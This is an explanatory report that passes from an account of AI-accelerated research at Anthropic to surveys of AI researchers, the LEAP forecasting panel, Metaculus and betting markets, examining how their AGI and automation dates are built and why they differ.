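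Davidson has changed his mind least about the middle link, from more research labour to faster progress. Extra labour helps less if researchers have to queue for computing power to run experiments. A speed-up of about 2 without a visible bottleneck refutes the economists who expected a bottleneck almost at once, but one could still appear later, which Davidson always thought more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so discovering them would have to wait for more hardware. He therefore moved strongly towards an early date for fully automated AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

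More computing power for experiments could also explain part of the acceleration METR saw. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which isn't the same as computing power for experiments. Under Cotra's formula, software progress 2.5 times as fast needs 6.25 times the labour if computing power for experiments stays on its old path, but only about 3 times the labour if Anthropic also doubled that computing power relative to the old path. In the second case, AI would be contributing much less, and the acceleration would last only as long as the company could keep buying hardware faster than before. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with that endorsement over the following weeks.

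Economists have studied the same question by looking at costs. Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research was not yet self-sustaining. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work is summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. These findings don't contradict METR, because a company that spends ever more on staff, hardware and AI can go twice as fast for a while, then slow down when its spending slows.

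The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at sums to solving famous problems within about three years. Both reward persistence and searching through many easy possibilities. The comparison is encouraging for the parts of research that a computer can score, but less so for deciding which question is worth a month of a company's computing power.

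Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a few weeks before METR's report. He cited diminishing returns, OpenAI's records showing that its agents could finish only short research tasks alone, and the absence of any visible acceleration. METR's internal scores have since weakened the last argument. The OpenAI records are still evidence against a superhuman AI researcher arriving within months, because the company's agents failed most half-day research tasks in October. In his later post, Naam explains that he uses hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published comparable detail. The best evidence for and against the loop therefore comes from different companies, and either may be unusual.

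Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, in November 2026. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil expects full automation around 2040. They disagree less about the next two years than their reputations suggest. Evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would be enough to raise Erdil's 20% to 50%. But without an explosion, Erdil's date is more than a decade later than Kokotajlo's, because all the remaining progress would then have to come at roughly the ordinary pace.

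### From AI research to other paid work

The AI Futures Project's simulation treats an AI that surpasses human experts at everything as a later milestone in AI research. Once AI can do the research, it develops the abilities it still lacks, and only the speed is in question. Tadepalli regards this step from automated research to the remaining abilities as the real point of dispute. People who forecast late dates usually accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but they expect other obstacles afterwards, such as collecting data in other fields. METR studied research at one AI company, so its report is not evidence about how long the stage after automation takes.

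The length of this stage is uncertain even within the simulation. In the spring, with Kokotajlo's parameters, getting from an automated coder to superintelligence took one year. When Lifland changed only the rate at which AI improves at research taste, using his own estimate, it took a year and nine months. A company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm, and in August the group lengthened the stage to account for this. Halstead also made the stage last at least six months in a quarter of his simulated futures, even if the model gives a shorter time, in case some step in real research has to wait for another.

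Such waiting is likely to matter more outside AI research. Suppose AI would take three more years at the old pace to match typical workers across office jobs, with two years of research that AI can speed up and one year of watching how its work turns out in real firms. If research becomes five times as fast, the total falls to about 17 months, and even at a hundred times as fast it is still just over a year.

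The slow part of automating the bookkeeper's job would be collecting feedback on the work. A computer can score code overnight, but whether a polite reminder got the receipt out of a difficult colleague is known only when the receipt arrives, and whether the accounts were right may not be known until the audit. Her firm may also be unwilling to let an AI company observe the work. Research could shorten this stage too, by finding ways to learn from far fewer examples or from realistic simulated offices. Any estimate of how well that would work is a guess, and the AI Futures Project's short interval between its milestones assumes it would work well.

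Public release adds another delay, because these forecasts date when a company first has a system internally. *AI 2027*'s model dated the arrival of a superhuman coder inside a company and allowed a little over a month before public release. When METR looked, Anthropic had three unreleased models ahead of its public ones. A company using its best model to build a better one may prefer to spend its scarce computing power on that work rather than on serving customers.

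AI could also reach the typical-adult threshold before it becomes a superhuman AI researcher, since such a researcher has to replace some of the most skilled people in the industry. Ordinary progress on computer use and memory might bring AI up to the bookkeeper's standard while human researchers are still choosing the experiments. AI would then reach the threshold without an intelligence explosion, and using the forecast date for automated research would put the threshold too late.

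## Surveys of AI researchers

The forecasts in the last section depend on numbers that a handful of people chose. Surveys ask thousands of researchers for a date and let them decide how to estimate it. Their dates are decades later than those forecasts, although they have been getting earlier.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known series of surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 it asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and when they could take over every occupation (full automation of labour). The table shows the year by which the combined answers give each milestone a 50% chance.

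| Survey | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labour | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| Summer 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The results up to 2023 are in the paper by Grace and colleagues, which gives 2060 as the second HLMI date. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* puts that date 37 years away, in 2059. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in September 2026, and the figures used here for that survey come from a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu (2026).

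The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved twelve or thirteen years earlier in the next survey, little more than a year later. ChatGPT launched between those two surveys. Forecasts for nearer events changed much less. Over the same period, the dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later.

Respondents to the 2023 survey also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. HLMI is much harder to reach than the typical-adult threshold, so anyone who gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 should give the threshold at least the same chance by then.

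### Who answers, and what AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts invites people who published in the previous year at leading AI venues. It used two conferences in 2022, and five conferences and a journal since 2023. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of those on its list. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. In a pilot, AI Impacts offered payment to about a thousand authors and nothing to another thousand. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. Payment probably helps bring in people without strong views about the future of AI.

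For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed the responses of people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

Nine in ten people did not answer, so those who did could be unusual. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, though researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. In the first three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

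Each respondent sees only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 researchers estimated when HLMI would arrive, and a separate group of 774 estimated when full automation would. AI Impacts asked half of each group how many years it would take before the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. It asked the other half for the chance that the event would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for full automation).

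The two versions of the question produced different results, although both cover three points on the same curve and should agree. Researchers who supplied the years typically gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Those who supplied the probabilities typically gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers to each version separately, the 50% date was 17 years away (2040) for researchers who supplied years and 34 years away (2057) for those who supplied probabilities.

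That difference is larger than the change between any two consecutive surveys. But AI Impacts has used both versions since 2016, so the bias should be similar each time, and the shift towards earlier dates is better established than any of the dates. In 2023, even the version that produces later dates gave a shorter wait than the previous survey's combined estimate of 37 years.

### How thousands of answers become one date

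Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a common two-parameter curve for waiting times, to each person's three pairs to get that person's probability for every year. They then average all respondents' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average crosses 50%.

Suppose that only three researchers respond. The first expects a 10% chance within a year and a half, 50% within 10 years and 90% within 33 years. The second gives waits of 3, 20 and 66 years, and the third 30, 200 and 664 years. For answers in these proportions, the gamma curve takes its simplest form. If m is the wait that a researcher gives for 50%, the chance that the event has happened after t years is

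p = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

| Years after the survey | First researcher | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 3% | 28% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 7% | 44% |
| 25 | 82% | 58% | 8% | 50% |
| 40 | 94% | 75% | 13% | 61% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 97% | 29% | 75% |

The three researchers' medians are 10, 20 and 200 years. Their averaged curve reaches 50% after about 25.5 years, later than the middle median of 20, because the third researcher's low probabilities lower the average. If her median were 40 years instead of 200, the averaged curve would reach 50% a little before 20 years. The averaged date can therefore be earlier or later than the middle researcher's.

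Averaging the probabilities limits the influence of extreme answers. If the third researcher had given a median of 2,000 years, the averaged curve would reach 50% only about three years later than before. The same change would raise the mean of the three medians from 77 years to 677. Nobody uses that mean, because a few enormous answers can distort it. In the real survey, such answers raised the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years.

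Extreme answers affect the later part of the curve much more than the earlier part. In the example, the average reaches 80% only after 150 years, while the second researcher's forecast reaches it after 46.

For early dates, the researchers who gave the highest probabilities raise the mean above the median. Among those who gave a probability of HLMI within ten years, the mean was 18% and the median 10%. The 10% chance by 2027 is also a mean, so the typical researcher in 2023 probably thought HLMI by that year was less than 10% likely.

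### How far the method moves the result

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. A gamma distribution can match two of a respondent's three points exactly but usually not all three, and for more than 15% of respondents the fit was extremely poor. One of them gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski first replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through every point. This made almost no difference to the combined result, since most of the original fits were acceptable.

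Two other changes had large effects. He took the median of everyone's probabilities for each year instead of the mean, and he pooled the answers on HLMI and full automation, giving each question equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

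(In this table the original method puts full automation at 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the paper.)

The year 2843 comes from respondents like the third researcher in the example, who keep the average below 80% for centuries. Taking the median removes their influence, along with that of the boldest respondents on the early dates. It has little effect on the 50% date for either question alone, so the move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling.

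Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and moderate confidence in pooling. He pools because readers tend to remember only one number, usually the earlier one. Of the first 20 papers he found that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

This complaint about how people use the survey is fair. The pooled date of 2073 is also a problem because it falls between two groups' very different answers and is close to neither.

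His other recommendation is to show how much researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave a chance of 1% or less to the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave 60% or more. The narrow band around the averaged curve in the paper by Grace and colleagues shows only how precisely the survey measures the average. With thousands of respondents, that band would be narrow however much they disagreed.

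### The gap between tasks and occupations

Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected full automation of occupations to become feasible 69 years after HLMI, and those surveyed in 2024 expected a gap of 56 years. Yet since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, full automation should be feasible at the same time as HLMI or soon after.

Nobody answered both questions in 2023, so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random, and random groups of this size should have nearly the same opinions on average, so the gap must come mostly from how people respond to the two questions.

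AI Impacts also asked 282 respondents to its 2023 survey to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists and to say what would follow. Their median answer was a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years. Such machines could take over every occupation, so this answer implies that full automation would probably follow HLMI within thirty years, which makes forecasts of a longer gap harder to defend.

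In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really imagine AI doing everything better than people while the world carries on as normal for several generations. He points out that AI would also be doing the AI research for two of those generations. He suspects the respondents chose not to think about it too hard.

Besides physical work and adoption, which the first section mentioned, Grace and colleagues point to two differences in how they presented the questions. First, only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who expect a war or another disaster to interrupt research would therefore have reason to give a later date for full automation. But the effect is too small to explain the gap. The second researcher in the example has a median of 20 years if nothing goes wrong. If she saw a one in five chance of a disaster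 that ended AI research for good before it succeeded, her median would be 28 years. For her median to be 56 years later, at 76 years, she would need to put that chance at about 46%.

The other difference is that the full automation group first estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Each person then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. They had therefore just considered one of the hardest cases when they were asked about full automation. The HLMI group had not, and may have read "every task" as something closer to "tasks in general". This seems the more promising explanation. AI Impacts could test it by first asking the HLMI group to name the hardest task.

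Adoption may also play a part, although respondents were told to ignore it in both questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", a reading the question rules out. If specialists writing a review can read the question that way, some researchers hurrying through a survey probably did too.

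The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation has narrowed from 105 years in 2022 to 56 because both waits have roughly halved. The two opinions are not converging, since respondents in each of the last three surveys expected full automation to be about four times as far away as HLMI.

Researchers are also sharply divided on full automation. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities they gave for 2080 and 2100 and found one large group near zero and another near certainty. The 50% date falls between the two groups, so it matches few researchers' beliefs.

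Grace and colleagues estimated a date in a third way, by asking researchers what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If a researcher started ten years ago and thinks her area has covered a third of the distance, the area would need another twenty years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI in the same survey and far below the 93 for full automation, although human-level performance in one area should be easier to reach than either.

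Adamczewski concedes that effects this large could justify calling expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than merely divided. Most AI researchers have no settled date in mind. They work one out when asked, and small changes in the question can move it by decades. Although the surveys are weak evidence for any particular year, they are still good evidence that researchers as a group have come to expect powerful AI much sooner than they did in 2022.

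### A question about the median paid worker

HLMI and full automation both require machines to do everything. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would do more than 90% of tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is much closer to the typical-adult threshold. They invited 2,652 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences in 2018, and 524 (about one in five) took part. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching this threshold by 2060.

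The 2060 date is almost the same as the HLMI dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though this question sets a much lower bar than HLMI and would be expected to produce a much earlier date.

Researchers probably paid little attention to the details of the definition and answered a vaguer question about when AI would reach the human level, though they may have believed that the last tenth of tasks would take hardly any extra time. The unexplained gap between HLMI and full automation also suggests that they overlooked the details, since those answers don't follow from what the definitions require either.

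The surveys support only limited inferences about ordinary paid work. The researchers who gave 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should give an earlier year for the typical-adult threshold, but the surveys cannot show how much earlier, because people asked in 2019 about the easier event did not give an earlier date.

Zhang and colleagues also asked some participants in the 2016 survey about HLMI again. The group's combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, whereas forecasts in later surveys moved earlier. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

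The 2019 answers are now seven years old and predate GPT-3. If their 50% date had moved as much as the HLMI date did between 2022 and 2024, it would be about 2043. That is only a guess, but probably a better one than 2060.

### Who is missing, and how old the answers are

AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish much less at the venues it uses. According to Portfolio.hu, the researchers who ran the December 2024 survey think this probably leaves staff of these companies under-represented.

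Including more researchers from AI companies would probably make the dates earlier. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Both groups thought that AI could come to improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the difference between the groups, but its direction is clear enough, since many early forecasts depend on explosive growth.

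The effect on the combined date would be modest if everyone's answer counted equally. Suppose company researchers should have made up a tenth of the sample, none of them took part, and all of them are 90% sure of HLMI within 20 years. The 2023 respondents who supplied probabilities gave an average of 35% for that period, and adding the missing tenth would raise it to 40%. Since the average rises by about one percentage point a year at that stage, the 50% date would be roughly five years earlier.

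Moving the date to the late 2020s would require giving company researchers much more weight than their number justifies, on the grounds that they know more. They do see unreleased models, which in 2026 have been far ahead of the public ones. But people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to join these companies, and once there they have money at stake. Academics who work on narrow technical problems may know little about what the best systems can do. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but may not be skilled at forecasting.

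The age of the survey answers may matter more than who gave them. The October 2023 results appeared as a preprint within three months, but the December 2024 results took 21 months. In spring 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still cited 2047 as the latest large survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

The people who forecast 2042 answered before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first results on the Remote Labor Index, and METR's report on Anthropic.

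Between October 2023 and December 2024, the HLMI date moved five years earlier. At the same pace, it would have reached about 2033 by December 2026. Opinions may not have kept moving at that rate, and researchers who expected their dates to keep moving earlier should have given earlier dates to begin with. But AI progress since the December 2024 survey has been faster than the long-run trend, so a new survey would probably give a date before 2042.

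## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

AI Impacts surveys a fresh sample of researchers each time, so its dates can move because people changed their minds or because different people answered. A forecasting panel questions the same people each time, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says may help to separate real changes of opinion from noise. Panels and public forecasting platforms also specify in advance what counts as the event happening, so they can score the answers and find out who forecasts well. The median dates for AGI from these panels and platforms run from the early 2030s to 2050.

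A written rule for judging a forecast can stop forecasters on both sides from claiming to be right, as a case from June 2026 shows. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, had just given even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

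### Who is on the LEAP panel

LEAP has surveyed its members roughly monthly since June 2025. At its launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-range questions about world events) and about 1,400 members of the American public. Members give numerical forecasts and explain them in writing.

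The institute compared each pair of the four expert groups on each suitable question in the first three waves. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is some evidence against the idea that AI Impacts' dates would be much earlier if more people from AI companies had answered. It isn't strong evidence, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the comparison grouped them with the rest of the industry.

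The panel has repeated one broad question so far. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, these increases reflect small changes in their views. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

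### What the panel's 2050 means

In the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation. Members first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

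The experts gave a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. Including this lowers their chance of AGI to about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the median answers to two questions. A news story that reports "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the panel's confidence.

The question is also about agreement, because a panellist who takes "every occupation" literally would vote no while even one occupation was in doubt. Agreement could easily take a few years, which would make the panel's date later than the date its members expect for the technology itself. But a few years can't explain much of the gap between 2027 and 2050.

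A footnote in the institute's own post misstates the threshold as AI that exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, which is the threshold the 2050 forecast refers to.

### A share reported as a probability

The institute made a more serious mistake with an earlier LEAP question, which also asked what panellists would say in future. It originally wrote in its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely matching a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose that scenario in 2030.

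A forecast of a vote share is not a probability. Someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far the numbers can come apart. Take a panellist who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She also thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of picking it by mistake if not. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then

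0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

Now suppose she expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" in the one case and 20% in the other. Her best answer to the question the survey actually asked depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, as titotal reports, she should answer with the average share, again 36%. If the penalty were the absolute error, she should answer 20%, the share in the more likely case, which also differs from the 23% she believes.

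Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and the description of the question ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster later said he had answered the wrong question. Nobody can tell how many others did the same, so the 23% is hard to interpret.

The institute corrected the text, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". It defended the question by arguing that a prediction about a vote can be scored objectively, unlike a forecast of "rapid progress". It also argued that the error did not affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report. He would have asked panellists directly what they believe, and added a question about the vote for scoring. That seems the better design, because readers want to know what the panellists believe.

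Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also objected to the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out that respondents had only three to choose from. Even the "slow" one included household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030, which may have led respondents to think of fast progress as normal. The institute replied that respondents who expected less progress could still pick "slow" as the best match. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post about another LEAP result left out nuance from the full report.

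The 2026 AGI question is better designed, since it asks for the probability that most panellists will agree, rather than the share who will. The wording also matters less when the event is likely. Given titotal's figures for the panel's reliability, someone who is 80% sure that AGI will exist should answer 76%.

### Eight-hour tasks by 2030, AGI by 2050

In the same wave, LEAP's members forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

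| Group (median answers) | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Even odds of 8 hours by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 would require the doubling time to lengthen suddenly to more than two years. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to between 10 and 20 months per doubling.

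METR published Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1-hour horizon on 8 May, before the survey closed. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from that, so on the trends described earlier, the horizon would reach it between autumn 2026 and early 2027. Some members may have expected METR to run out of suitable tasks, or may have answered each question without checking it against the other. The institute had already noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that test results were outpacing most of the panel's short-range forecasts.

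The experts also put AGI twenty years after the eight-hour task. Going from eight hours to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes about eight doublings. Spread over twenty years, that is one doubling every two and a half years, but at seven months per doubling it would take less than five years in total. Both forecasts can be right only if progress slows sharply, or if an AI could do a year's software work and still be far from matching the best professionals in every other desk job.

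The second belief is reasonable, because METR's software tasks leave out much of ordinary office work, while LEAP's definition covers every desk occupation. So the 2030 and 2050 dates don't contradict each other. But this means that most of the twenty-year gap rests on the panel's estimate of something no benchmark measures, and that the panel's AGI date is weak evidence of when AI will reach the typical-adult threshold.

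The panel has not updated the date since. The institute's reports on the next two waves give forecasts for worlds with slow and rapid progress, but no new date for AGI. The latest, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers answers up to 7 July 2026. The 2050 figure therefore predates GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

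Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and the combined forecast for each question changes as people revise their answers. Its two best-known AGI questions date from 2020. A user, Anthony (2020), wrote one about "weakly general AI". The other is about the "first general AI system" and has much harder tests. In both, a single system has to pass every test.

The table lists the criteria for the easier question, as Metaculus (2023) displayed them, and for the harder question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder question's criteria for a prediction market.

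| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for human in a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot contest | Pass for human for two hours, in text, images and audio, with judges who try to expose it |
| Understanding | 90% on sentences where one must work out what a pronoun refers to | An average of 90% on exam questions from many subjects, and at least 75% in each |
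| Technical skill | Beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam | 90% on programming problems of the kind set in job interviews |
| Something else | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s video game, after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from its instructions, using robotic hands |

A demonstration of such a system, or a credible statement from its developers that they have one, settles the easier question. If people dispute the claim, Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* leaves the decision to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The question uses the date when the system's abilities became public. An AI could therefore be able to pass for some time before anyone demonstrates it, because companies earn little from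 a model that can explore a forty-year-old video game.

Hardly any of these tasks resemble the bookkeeper's work. Her job doesn't involve building model cars, and neither question requires an AI to keep a set of accounts accurate for a month or find out which receipts are missing. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the harder question is too strict because it requires robotics, where AI lags, and too lenient because it requires no long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

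The medians below are for the harder question. They come from 80,000 Hours, dated copies of Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, and Metaculus's list of questions in July 2026.

| Date of the forecast | Median | 25% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | – | – |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 | April 2038 |
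| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 | December 2041 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 | June 2045 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – | – |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | – | – |

Most of the fall came before 2025. During 2025 the median date rose by more than three years, although METR's time horizons were doubling every few months. The median barely changed in the first half of 2026. In the July list, the date for weakly general AI was August 2028.

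It isn't clear why the forecast for the harder question moved later. The mix of forecasters may have changed, since Metaculus, unlike LEAP, does not hold its membership fixed, and the number of participants grew from 1,499 in the February copy of the page to 1,741 in the August copy. Another possible reason is the question's robotics requirement. A commenter on titotal's post notes that Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, within about a year of their AGI date. If they expect assembling the model car to take longest, the 2032 forecast is mainly about robots' dexterity, and they could consistently expect AI to do the bookkeeper's work several years sooner.

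Metaculus also forecasts paid work directly in its Labor Automation Hub. Forecasters there expect total US employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, whereas the official projection is a rise of about 3%. They expect jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI to fall by 17.2%, with software developers and financial specialists among those seeing the largest declines, and the working week to shorten from 38 hours to 34.

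These forecasts are about what employers will do, so they don't tell us when AI will be able to do the work. Patrick Molgaard, one of the forecasters, notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve after 2010, even though digital cameras had already made their work obsolete. With a similar lag, a 17% fall by 2035 is compatible with AI reaching the typical-adult threshold around 2030. It is harder to reconcile with AI reaching that threshold in 2027 and firms adopting the technology quickly.

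### Smaller groups and betting markets

Two groups of forecasters with strong records gave answers nearly two decades apart to a question like Metaculus's harder one. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in a 2022 tournament typically gave AGI a 25% chance by about 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a small team of very successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave it about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains part of the gap, since Samotsvety's dates had been considerably later in 2022. Selection probably explains some of it too, because people who join a team with a special interest in AI tend to think AI is important.

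Betting markets add little so far. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the market that copies Metaculus's harder question had about 23 traders by April 2026 and a mean date of 2036. A few very late dates can raise a mean, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with Metaculus's median of 2032. In another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders gave a 76% chance that the first AI to pass the Metaculus question's tests won't deserve to be called AGI.

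Real money would bring in more traders, but unless the market pays interest on stakes, its price will understate the probability of distant events. Suppose a contract pays one dollar in twenty years if AGI exists by then. A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay no more than 38 cents for it, even if she is certain it will pay out.

### How far a record on short questions carries

The evidence for trusting superforecasters comes from questions that resolve within about a year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is far shorter than the wait until 2047.

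Larger collections of forecasts also do well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Exceptions included some highly consequential subjects, on which the forecasts were systematically biased. The longest questions ran for years, not decades, and no one can test a platform's calibration on a kind of event that has never happened.

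Experts in the subject haven't clearly forecast better than non-experts either. In the 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast long-term risks and also answered questions that resolved sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the sooner-resolving questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the past year and a half of AI progress the most.

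Forecasters' accuracy on questions about AI progress in 2025 did not show whose AGI date to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, and the second group's slight advantage was not statistically significant. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Mechanize could agree on next year's test scores and still be a decade or more apart on AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean for real work.

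Waiting to see whether AGI arrives also teaches very little about which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 2035 and gives AGI a 12% chance by the end of 2028, while another has a median of 2050 and gives it 3%. If 2028 ends without AGI, someone who had trusted them equally should favor the second forecaster only slightly, by 52% to 48%.

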